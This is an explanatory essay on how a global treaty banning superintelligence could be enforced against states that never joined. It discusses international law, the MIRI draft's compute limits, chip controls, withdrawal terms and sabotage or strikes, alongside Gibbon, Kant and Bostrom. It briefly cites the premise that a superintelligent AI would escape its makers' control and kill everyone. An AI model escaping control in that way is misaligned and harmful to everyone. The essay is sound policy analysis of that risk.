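# Enforcing global AI rules on states that never joined, and whether any refuge would remain

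## What it means for a global regime to leave no refuge

Some proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would apply to every country, whether or not its government had agreed to them. The rationale is that if superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) could kill or permanently disempower everyone, a ban that even one state breaks protects nobody, so the ban must be enforced on that state too. In this section, a regime means the rules, institutions and member states of such an agreement, and a non-member is a state that never joined or has left. A regime with power over non-members raises an old political question about what happens to people who disagree with an authority, or suffer under it, when no territory is beyond its reach.

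In a hypothetical case, ninety states, including the United States and China, have signed a treaty against building superintelligence. A mid-sized country with cheap gas and tens of thousands of specialised AI chips has not signed, and has begun to train a model larger than the treaty permits. Its government may think the danger is exaggerated, want the medicines and money that superintelligence could bring, or doubt that the signatories would share them. The signatories give it thirty days to switch off the data centre and let inspectors in, or lose the data centre. If it refuses, spare parts stop arriving, then foreign banks freeze the government's accounts, then malware appears in the cooling system. The last step would be a missile strike. The model agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published in November 2025 (the MIRI draft) provides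 for similar measures, including sabotage, seizure and military action, against a project that breaks its ban.

The members have a strong reason to want that data centre shut. But the power to shut it also matters to people who later come to think the regime mistaken, or who find that a faction has taken it over. Ordinarily they could look abroad for asylum, a printing press, or a government that shows a different approach can work. If the regime effectively enforces its rules in every state, member or not, it has full coverage. How much refuge would then remain abroad depends on exactly what the regime can reach, and by what right or force.

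### Consent, and the ways round it

By default, a global AI treaty does not bind a state that never joined it. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a "third State", meaning one that is not a party, unless that state consents (FCDO, 1980). *Article 34*, a scholarly commentary on the provision, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states but notes that it is not absolute.

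Under article 35, a treaty creates a duty for a non-member only if the parties intended it to and the non-member accepted the duty expressly and in writing, so silence does not count as acceptance. For a right, article 36 presumes that the non-member assents until it indicates otherwise. A regime could therefore grant non-members a right to its medical AI and presume that they accept it, but it could not presume that they accept the ban.

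A treaty rule can still come to bind outsiders as custom, which article 38 leaves open. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to. This usually takes years, and on the common view a state is not bound by the rule if it objects openly while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. A government that publicly carries on the forbidden activity is likely to object in this way.

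Leaving a treaty is harder than never joining it. Under article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. The drafters of an AI ban could therefore make withdrawal unlawful, or at least open to serious dispute, by leaving out a withdrawal clause.

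The members might instead press the country to sign. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter, even if the country later accepts it. The article does not cover economic pressure. A group of developing states wanted it included at the conference that drafted the Convention, but got a separate declaration condemning it instead. So a government that signs because it cannot otherwise buy chips has legally consented. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has already called for a milder form of this pressure. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he argued at a UN-backed AI safety summit in Barbados in late 2026 that states and companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets.

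If the country still refuses, the members need a route that does not depend on its signature. Article 2(6) of the Charter of the United Nations looks made for the purpose: the organisation is to ensure that non-members of the UN act in accordance with its principles, so far as peace and security require. In 1945 that covered a good part of the world. Almost every state has since joined, and the provision has little left to do. (Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced AI chips, is outside the UN, though governments dispute whether it is a state at all.)

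UN membership matters far more. Each member has agreed in advance to carry out the decisions of the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can determine that something threatens the peace, order all members to cut trade and communications with a state, and authorise military force. The foreign minister's country never signed the AI treaty, but because it signed the Charter, the Council's fifteen governments can impose the treaty's contents on it. The Council did something close to this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Resolution 1373 obliged every state to criminalise and freeze terrorist funding, partly on the lines of a 1999 treaty that only a handful of states had then ratified. Article 2(5) also forbids all members, including the target's allies, to assist a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action.

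The veto limits this route. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a Chapter VII decision, and none of them will vote for sanctions on itself or, in most cases, on a state it has decided to protect. A regime that relied on the Council alone would never have full coverage, because it could reach middling countries but not these five, which include the two states that lead in AI and are best placed to do the damage.

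That leaves self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and some governments stretch it to imminent attacks. A training run is neither in any ordinary sense, since no one has used force and the developers may intend no harm. The members would have to argue that defence will be impossible once superintelligence exists, so the last chance to act comes before there is anything to defend against. This argument has some merit, since it follows from the same fear that motivates the ban. But it substitutes an estimate of what a computer program may do for an actual attack, and any government can produce such an estimate about any rival. Self-defence also needs no vote, because a state acts first and reports to the Security Council afterwards. Of all the routes, this one reaches furthest and has the weakest check. If the claim fails and the Council has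 given no mandate, even a note threatening force is unlawful, since article 2(4) forbids threats as well as the use of force.

### Three things a non-member may keep

Lawyers tend to treat "outside" as a legal status. For someone who needs somewhere to run to, the status is the least of it.

A non-member may keep its legal freedom from the rule, meaning that no treaty, custom or Council decision obliges it to close the data centre. It may keep its practical freedom, meaning that nobody can or will stop it. And it may keep the capacity to defend itself and to develop, so that in twenty years it still has an economy, an army and a secure computer network that its neighbours have to take seriously. A state can have any one of these without the others. A permanent member of the Council that signed the ban and then cheated would have a great deal of practical freedom but no legal freedom. A poor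 country that never signed, and could never have afforded the chips, has legal freedom but lacks the other two.

China's position in late 2026 shows that even a great power may be unable to get chips it is legally free to run. No treaty limits the chips China may use, but in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia, as the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence. The US Commerce Department had just tightened the restrictions again, extending them to data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. The United States imposed these limits alone, under its own export law and without a global regime. China still has the capacity to develop its own chips. Bessent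 attributed low Chinese orders for the H200 to an effort to build a domestic supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. A smaller state under the same restrictions would have no such effort to rely on.

A refuge, in the sense that matters for correcting a regime's errors, is a jurisdiction where people, ideas or institutions are beyond the regime's effective reach. A formally independent state does not provide one if it lacks the capacity to refuse the regime's requests, a problem that discussions of AI treaties usually give too little attention. Suppose the regime's members give up superintelligence but keep very good narrower systems for cyber-defence, drug design and logistics, and deny non-members the chips to build their own. Each year a non-member becomes a little less able to refuse a request, and sooner or later someone asks it to hand over a fugitive or close a newspaper.

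### Banning one act everywhere, or governing everything everywhere

A global ban on training superintelligence would not necessarily eliminate every kind of refuge. The regime enforcing it might have no power over taxes, churches, newspapers, elections or the treatment of refugees. A dissident could still flee from one member state to another, or to a non-member, and write pamphlets there against the ban. She could not find a place to build superintelligence, but most people who value foreign refuges have never wanted them for that purpose.

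So anyone who objects to full coverage needs to explain how a narrow prohibition turns into a wide power, and some explanations deserve a hearing. The chips that train a banned model also run hospitals, banks and weather forecasts, so whoever checks that nobody is training one learns a good deal about what everyone is computing. If the rules extend from hardware to research, they also cover what scientists may publish and discuss. Sanctions and sabotage can be used for other purposes too. Malware that stops one data centre can stop another that the members dislike for different reasons. This expansion isn't inevitable, since a regime could confine itself to counting very large clusters and leave nearly everything else alone. But the scope of the prohibition is a poor guide to the scope of the power, so any assessment has to consider what the enforcers can do as well as what they have forbidden.

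It also matters whether the members obey their own ban on superintelligence. If nobody has it, the enforcers are ordinary governments with police, rivalries and blind spots. If the members built it together while denying it to others, they would be a different sort of authority.

### Gibbon, Kant and the singleton

In 1776, Edward Gibbon described the danger of a power that no one can escape, in the third chapter of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. Once the empire belonged to one man, he wrote, "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies," because they had nowhere worth fleeing to. He contrasted Rome with the Europe of his own day, which was divided among independent states. He thought that a tyrant there would feel some restraint from the example of other rulers, fear of censure, the advice of allies and the threat of enemies, and that the tyrant's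 victim could cross a border and find safety, a new career, the freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge.

Gibbon knew that Rome did not fill the world. Beyond its frontier he listed ocean, deserts, hostile tribes with unknown languages, and dependent kings who would gladly hand over a fugitive to win the emperor's favour. Hardly any of this offered a Roman senator refuge. The dependent kings were in the same position as a non-member state that is still legally independent but can no longer refuse the regime's demands. Gibbon's list of restraints on the tyrant is equally relevant, because most of them protect people who never leave home.

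In the same chapter, Gibbon names the years from the death of Domitian to the accession of Commodus, roughly 96 to 180, as the time when the human race was happiest. The emperors' power was absolute then too, but decent men held it. Gibbon observes that their subjects' happiness depended on the character of one person, and that a worse heir was bound to come eventually. On this view, the decency of a regime's founders is little evidence that the regime is safe.

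Immanuel Kant reached a similar preference by another argument. In the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he conceded that separate neighbouring states live in a condition of latent war, but still thought this better than a universal monarchy in which one power has absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as the territory under them grows, leading to a "soulless despotism" that roots out the seeds of good and finally collapses into anarchy. He wanted a league of free states that would prevent war without ruling its members. His prediction of collapse rests on the difficulty of governing distant provinces by letter and horse. If AI makes surveillance and administration easy at any distance, a universal government might not decay as he expected.

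The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?* gave the modern debate its term. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, and a set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement. An AI treaty with full coverage is hard to classify under this definition. It would control one activity and leave most features of the world alone, which suggests that it is not a singleton, but that activity is the most likely source of a challenger to the dominant power. Bostrom uses the term neutrally. A singleton could end arms races and wars, but if it went wrong, nothing independent of it would remain to correct it.

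Lock-in is a separate idea. It means a state of affairs that has become extremely hard or impossible to reverse. A singleton with working courts, elections and amendment procedures might reverse itself every decade, while a world of many rivals might lock itself into something terrible that none of them chose. The two ideas are linked by how mistakes get corrected. Members of a regime can correct a mistake through their own procedures (correction from inside), or people the regime does not control can force or inspire the change through example, pressure, shelter or resistance (correction from outside). A regime that covers everything leaves only correction from inside. If it fully covers just one activity, it removes outside correction for that activity, and how much further the loss spreads is disputed.

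### Where AI diplomacy stood in late 2026

No binding global regime for AI exists, and the two states that any such regime would need have agreed on little beyond talking. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which nearly match except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Ahead of the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The best-publicised result was an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should take part in military decisions that use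 AI, but no written statement from the talks included it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). While an American president opposes all "globalist regulation", the Security Council route to a global regime is closed.

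The wider forums have got no further. All 193 UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the General Assembly has since created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their job is to assess evidence and build agreement, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). At a February 2026 conference on military AI, 35 of the 85 states present signed its pledge, but the United States and China did not. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years and no commitment to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. In Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to establish a framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls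 for independent oversight of AI risks* mentions alongside this request the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that American AI executives signed with Trump in September and that consists mainly of self-regulation. Some politicians want much more. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, calling on Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence". The detailed plans for enforcing such a ban in countries that refuse it have come mostly from researchers and campaigners.

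## How AI proposals would reach states that did not join

Most arms-control treaties can work even if a few states stay out. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did the same after leaving it. The treaty was still useful because other countries can survive one country getting the bomb. The MIRI draft argues that superintelligence would be different, because a system built with anything like present methods would probably escape its makers' control and kill everybody, including the citizens of every country that kept the ban.

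### Why one hold-out might be enough

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the MIRI draft, also expect hold-outs to catch up quickly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimated that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might draw level in around six months. If America and China both paused and nothing stopped anyone else, catching up would probably take a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025 about reaching the current frontier, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much further off superintelligence is.

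A partial pause might be worse than none. In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI's governance team argues that careful developers would slow down while reckless ones carried on. A hold-out state also damages the agreement long before it finishes building its AI. Members must pay to monitor it, their companies lose customers to it and lobby against the agreement, and a member that wants to cheat can move its laboratory there. If members doubt that anyone can stop the hold-out, those with chips may abandon the agreement and race it.

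The argument follows from its premise but depends heavily on it. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, far below what MIRI expects. Scher and colleagues reply that one chance in ten is already unacceptable, which seems right to governments that follow others' lead only if they give little weight to the nine in ten chance that AI does not cause extinction.

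Such a government wants superintelligence mainly because its rivals might get it, and it may think a 90% chance of wealth and power is worth the risk.

The claim that one hold-out is enough to defeat the rules also applies only to a state that could build the AI they restrict. Most governments could not train a frontier model this decade even if they tried. Keeping them unable to do so matters far more to the regime than getting them to sign. The MIRI draft follows this logic by keeping chips away from most outsiders and reserving force for the rest.

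### What the ban counts

The number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. So Articles II and IV prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve the run. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train freely.

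The upper threshold is deliberately low, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds every year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, used about three times as much computation as the threshold, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of that year.

Article V requires any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a private owner could realistically reach only the lower threshold. On the same assumptions, a country with 20,000 H100s would cross the upper threshold in about fourteen hours.

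A clause in the draft's definitions may matter more to outsiders than any of these numbers. Members must assume that a project is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the Article IV limits without authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body, the regime's inspectorate. A non-member government that trained a model large enough to break those limits, whether for its hospitals or in its own language, would have to prove that it was not pursuing superintelligence. It would have no forum in which to do so, because the draft's dispute procedure is open only to members.

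### Chips, clouds and people

Controls on chips come first because few companies can make them. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Under Article VI, a member that wants to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to a non-member faces a presumption of denial. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so MIRI expects a non-member's existing stock to dwindle. The controls depend heavily on China, which is building its own supply chain. No outsider could realistically replace the missing chips if China joined, but the controls would fail against China, the most important state to restrain, if it stayed out.

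Article VI also bars members from selling non-AI "advanced computer chips" to non-members unless the Technical Body authorises and tracks the sale. The draft defines an advanced chip as any made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology is about fifteen years old. Read literally, the clause covers processors for phones, cars and internet routers. The members might approve nearly all of these sales, but a non-member would depend on their permission for much of its ordinary electronics.

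A country without chips could rent time on someone else's. The draft permits this because Article VII puts members' clusters under continuous verification, with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Verification may also include a mechanism for switching chips off remotely if the regime cannot verify their use. Scher and colleagues add that members could go further and ban non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. A non-member whose banks and hospitals ran on rented computing would then have good reason to avoid disputes with members on any issue.

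People are harder to count than chips. The same authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only some hundreds are critical to frontier work. A few who emigrated could greatly advance a non-member's AI research. Article VIII therefore forbids members to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. It is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The article binds governments, but MIRI's post describes duties that "travel with people and organizations", and MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-member.

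Here the ban on an act comes closest to closing a refuge. A novelist who emigrated to denounce the regime would break none of its rules, but a computer scientist who moved abroad to show by experiment that the regime had drawn its line in the wrong place would be a criminal at home. Article X of the draft requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers who report forbidden work, but not to researchers who emigrate to do it.

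The articles contain no specific remedy for cheap foreign AI services, which could undercut companies that bear the cost of compliance. MIRI suggests import bans, which would deprive non-member states of revenue and give companies in member states less reason to lobby their governments to leave. The bans would also make it harder for people in member states to judge foreign systems for themselves.

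The regime's reach is weakest against secret projects. Article X encourages members to spy on non-members and share what they find, but does not require it, and only members have agreed to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of 10,000 H100s from outside. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Police and tax authorities can look for smaller clusters inside a member state, but nobody does this for the regime in a non-member state.

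Under the paper's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would cross the prohibited line in about twelve days, and 100 would cross it in about four months. Models of that size already exist and have not killed anyone, so this is less alarming than it sounds. A run a hundred times larger would take the 1,000 chips more than three years. But if research continued outside the regime and efficiency kept improving at the same yearly rate, the same hidden cluster would become about eighty times more useful in four years. It looks feasible to enforce the rules against all large projects, but reaching all the small ones too would require something close to a police force in every country.

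### When a state refuses openly

Suppose the country with cheap gas openly announces that it will continue. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, explains that Article I does not require members to enforce the ban on outsiders, only to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by those who do. A member that opposes bombing may decline to take part, but it may not obstruct the members that carry it out.

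Article XII allows a member to take what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotage, seizure and military attack, if there is credible evidence that any state or group is working towards superintelligence or is about to. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member must first try other means, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

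The article says "a State Party may undertake" these actions, so one member can decide on its own that the evidence is credible and the emergency real. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, reviews the action for compliance, but the article does not require its approval beforehand. The draft also limits the purpose and length of an attack. Scher and colleagues reason that AI may move too fast for committees, and that no treaty will stop a frightened state from defending itself. The second point is true, but under the draft all the other members also promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions. A small state that relied on a powerful ally would lose much of that protection when the ally joined.

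### The price of leaving

A member can leave lawfully under Article XV, but the terms are harsher than in many treaties. It must decide that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and give twelve months' notice. During those months, it must help the regime certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. In practice, it must give up every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions.

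This would be a painful loss for a country with a few data centres, but South Korea would have to dismantle or surrender one of its largest industries, because the same equipment also makes chips that have nothing to do with AI. A country in that position could hardly use its right to withdraw.

The drafters also considered harsher versions. They mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. They also raise the possibility of moving key equipment to third countries, where the others could seize it. All of these measures would make the regime more durable by making it pointless to leave.

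The withdrawal terms are this severe because a state could otherwise join, import chips and factories as a member in good standing, then leave and use them. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed that an exit clause can serve as a step in a weapons programme. But these terms treat a government that honestly concludes the regime is mistaken or corrupt the same as one that has been cheating. They also give cautious governments a reason never to join. A state that stays out keeps the chips it already owns, at least until they fail or somebody attacks them, while a state that joins and later leaves has to hand them over.

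### Whether a strike would be legal

Refusing to sell chips is easy to justify legally, because no general rule obliges states to trade with each other and trade agreements usually leave room for security measures. Planting malware in another country's data centre is harder to justify, because it ordinarily breaches a duty to that country. A state may lawfully commit some such breaches in response to another state's wrongful act (a countermeasure), but a country that never accepted the ban does not clearly commit a wrongful act by training a model.

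*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on AI regulation, argues that human rights law has absorbed the principle of precaution, and that states therefore have a duty to cooperate against the threat from AI. If so, a reckless state might be in breach of international law even if it never joined an AI treaty. The paper is about regulation and litigation, though, and countermeasures against such a breach could not involve armed force. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies such rules, stated this limit in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

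Without a Security Council mandate, the only remaining legal basis for force is self-defence, on which Article XII relies. The article uses the term "pre-emptive" action, which lawyers usually reserve for force against an imminent attack. They call it prevention when the danger is still taking shape. The classic test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* on the American side of the Niagara River because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wanted proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A coalition that had just given its target thirty days' notice would struggle to meet that standard.

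Some lawyers have proposed looser tests of imminence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, argued in 2012 that imminence should depend partly on the scale of the expected attack and on whether there will be a later chance to stop it. Both considerations fit superintelligence fairly well. But Bethlehem was writing about attacks by armed groups, and his principles still require an attack. A laboratory that accidentally loses control of its own software has not obviously attacked anyone, even if many people die. The members would have a better case against a hold-out that wanted superintelligence as a weapon, but that is not MIRI's main worry.

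Precedent gives little support for a right to use force against states that never joined. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general concluded in 2004 that states should take any case for preventive military action to the Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Those episodes show that states do such things, but they don't establish a right to do them. Iran and Iraq had also both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither was a country that had never accepted the ban.

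The plea of necessity would not excuse Protective Actions that amount to aggression. It allows a state to break a rule when nothing else will save an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and human survival surely qualifies as an essential interest. But the International Law Commission excluded breaches of the most fundamental norms, of which the prohibition of aggression is the usual example. The members' promise not to regard Protective Actions as aggression doesn't change this. It cannot bind the target, which never made it, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties under its article 103.

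A strike without the Council's approval would therefore very probably be illegal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". Illegality might not stop leaders who believed that everyone was about to die, but it would make bases and overflight rights harder to get and give the target a credible claim of self-defense if it retaliated.

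### What the non-member keeps

A non-member keeps almost all of its legal freedom, but its practical freedom depends on what it wants to do. It can run existing models, train small ones, and publish any criticism of the regime. It can probably also shelter dissidents from member states, as long as they aren't AI researchers. If it has a large data centre and uses it for a training run the rules forbid, it can continue only until a member decides to act. A nuclear-armed state would have much longer than a state without nuclear weapons.

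A non-member loses the most in capacity, and no single event gives its allies something to protest. Its old chips fail and it needs permission to replace them, while members' companies and armies go on using AI under supervision. Scher and colleagues count this difference as an incentive to join, and it would probably be a powerful one. The draft leaves refuges in place but steadily weakens the governments that would have to defend them.

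### Other ways to reach outsiders

Other plans use fewer instruments. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agreement under which signatories restrict non-signatories' access to high-end hardware and give each other technical support. His limit on training, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's. This would leave a non-member far more room for ordinary AI, but also more room to get close to building dangerous systems. Export controls alone would not stop a state that already has enough chips or can make its own.

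*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft built around the same kind of limit. It includes emergency response plans, whistleblower protection, and negotiations to set up an enforcement agency. This postpones the decision on how to enforce the cap, which may be sensible diplomacy, since states find it easier to sign a cap than to agree in advance on which violators they will use military force against.

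*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It argues that no great power can safely let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival will either lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Each power will therefore sabotage its rivals' projects, and each will hold back because it expects to be sabotaged. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and considers it a description of the AI superpowers' current position.

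*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would read a laboratory's messages, then hackers would secretly spoil its training runs, then open cyberattacks would hit its cooling or power supply. Missiles would come after that, though the paper argues they would seldom be necessary. Building data centres underground would not help much, since it could take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and saboteurs could still reach them. To keep the stand-off stable, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections.

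This arrangement leaves the great powers much more independent than the MIRI draft does, since neither the United States nor China would have to accept a common council. Someone fleeing one could still find protection in the other. Weaker countries fare worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines the same scenario, notes that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. A small state has neither, so it can suffer sabotage but cannot threaten it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep AI chips from "rogue actors", among whom they include small pariah states. Such a state has no treaty it could join in exchange for supervised chips, and no written rules on what it may safely build.

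The sabotage scheme is also a doubtful way to enforce a lasting ban. It restrains a state only when a rival notices what that state is doing and is frightened enough to act. If two governments both came to think superintelligence was controllable, they might stop threatening each other. The scheme's proponents do not intend the stand-off to last for decades, which is a serious shortcoming for MIRI, because it wants a halt for as long as the science requires.

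### Whether anyone would need forcing

All these plans assume that some states will want to break the ban. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that rational governments mostly would not, because a race to superintelligence would risk war between great powers, loss of control, and the end of democracy in the country that won. A government that understood this would want to race only if it expected others to, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

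In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Even quite poor verification could therefore be enough to prevent a race. They conclude that states that understood the danger would need little enforcement, and that the prospect of conflict might be enough by itself.

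The result is sensitive to the payoff for racing alone. Suppose a government believes that it could control superintelligence, and values winning at 12 points instead of 2. Racing then gives it 12 points rather than 10 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. It should therefore race even if it trusts the rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed, and acknowledge that they do not argue for this. Their argument works well against the case for an American race, which rests on the same assumption, but it is less useful for forecasting how every government will behave.

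The more states that can build superintelligence, the more likely it is that at least one will not see the danger as MIRI does. If twenty states could build it, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of seeing the danger, the chance that all twenty would see it would be only about 36 per cent. The MIRI draft is written to deal with states that do not see the danger. Scher and colleagues want military action available as a last resort so that deterrence holds "even towards actors who wrongly perceive" recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. They prefer to state this option in the text because a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because written conditions make the power harder to abuse.

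MIRI's position is closer to Katzke and Futerman's than it looks, since both rely on fear of conflict to keep states in line. They differ on how many governments will misjudge the danger, and nobody has good evidence about that. MIRI's answer has a further difficulty, because it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is refusing the ban out of foolishness or because it has learned something the members have not. Article XII leaves that judgment to the member that wants to attack.

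North Korea can be cited on both sides of the argument over whether states would accept a ban on superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because it understands that nobody wins a nuclear war. The page concludes that any country which understood superintelligence would join the ban and help enforce it. But the book argues that merely building superintelligence would be fatal, and North Korea did build its nuclear weapons, after years of warnings. The sanctions that followed did not persuade it to give them up.

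## What earlier regimes did to states that stayed out

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China led a coalition against superintelligence, nearly every other state would join. Some would join because they understood the danger and others for security and access to AI infrastructure, while sanctions could persuade reluctant states. Earlier regimes partly support this. Every country has joined one of them, but another has failed for half a century to sway a few determined governments. The regimes also differ in what remained outside their reach and in who corrected mistaken rules.

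### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, permits nuclear weapons to the five states that had exploded one before 1967 and forbids them to every other member. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join on those terms. In 1974 India tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and from 1992 they generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to any state other than the recognised five unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. When India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions and the Security Council told them to give up their programmes.

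India and Pakistan kept their nuclear weapons, and the pressure on them didn't last. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its export rule for India, which the United States wanted as a partner. Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, faced little pressure to begin with. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a weapon in 2006 and has been under UN sanctions ever since. Four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are therefore outside the treaty. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, but the end of the Cold War in southern Africa and the approaching end of white rule probably had more to do with that than pressure from the suppliers.

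None of these outsiders has suffered an air strike on its nuclear sites, but three treaty members have. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Three cases are too few to show that joining makes a country more likely to be bombed. On a rough count, some fifteen states pursued a bomb after 1970, six of them from outside the treaty (India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil). If the attackers had picked three of the fifteen at random, the chance of picking no outsiders would have been a little under one in five.

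Enmity with Israel and the lack of a protector or nuclear weapons probably explain the choice of targets better than treaty membership does. Staying out did not guarantee safety either. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on nuclear sites in China, which had not joined. In the 1980s Israel reportedly considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant.

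Membership gave Iran's attackers something to cite. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement on 12 June 2025, Israel attacked the next day, and the United States hit three sites on 22 June, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, a Persian text of a November 2026 IAEA report. Israel had been planning the operation for months, so the finding was at most a justification. Still, a state that never signed an inspection agreement cannot be found in breach of one, and it has no inspectors reporting on its plants to a board that includes its enemies.

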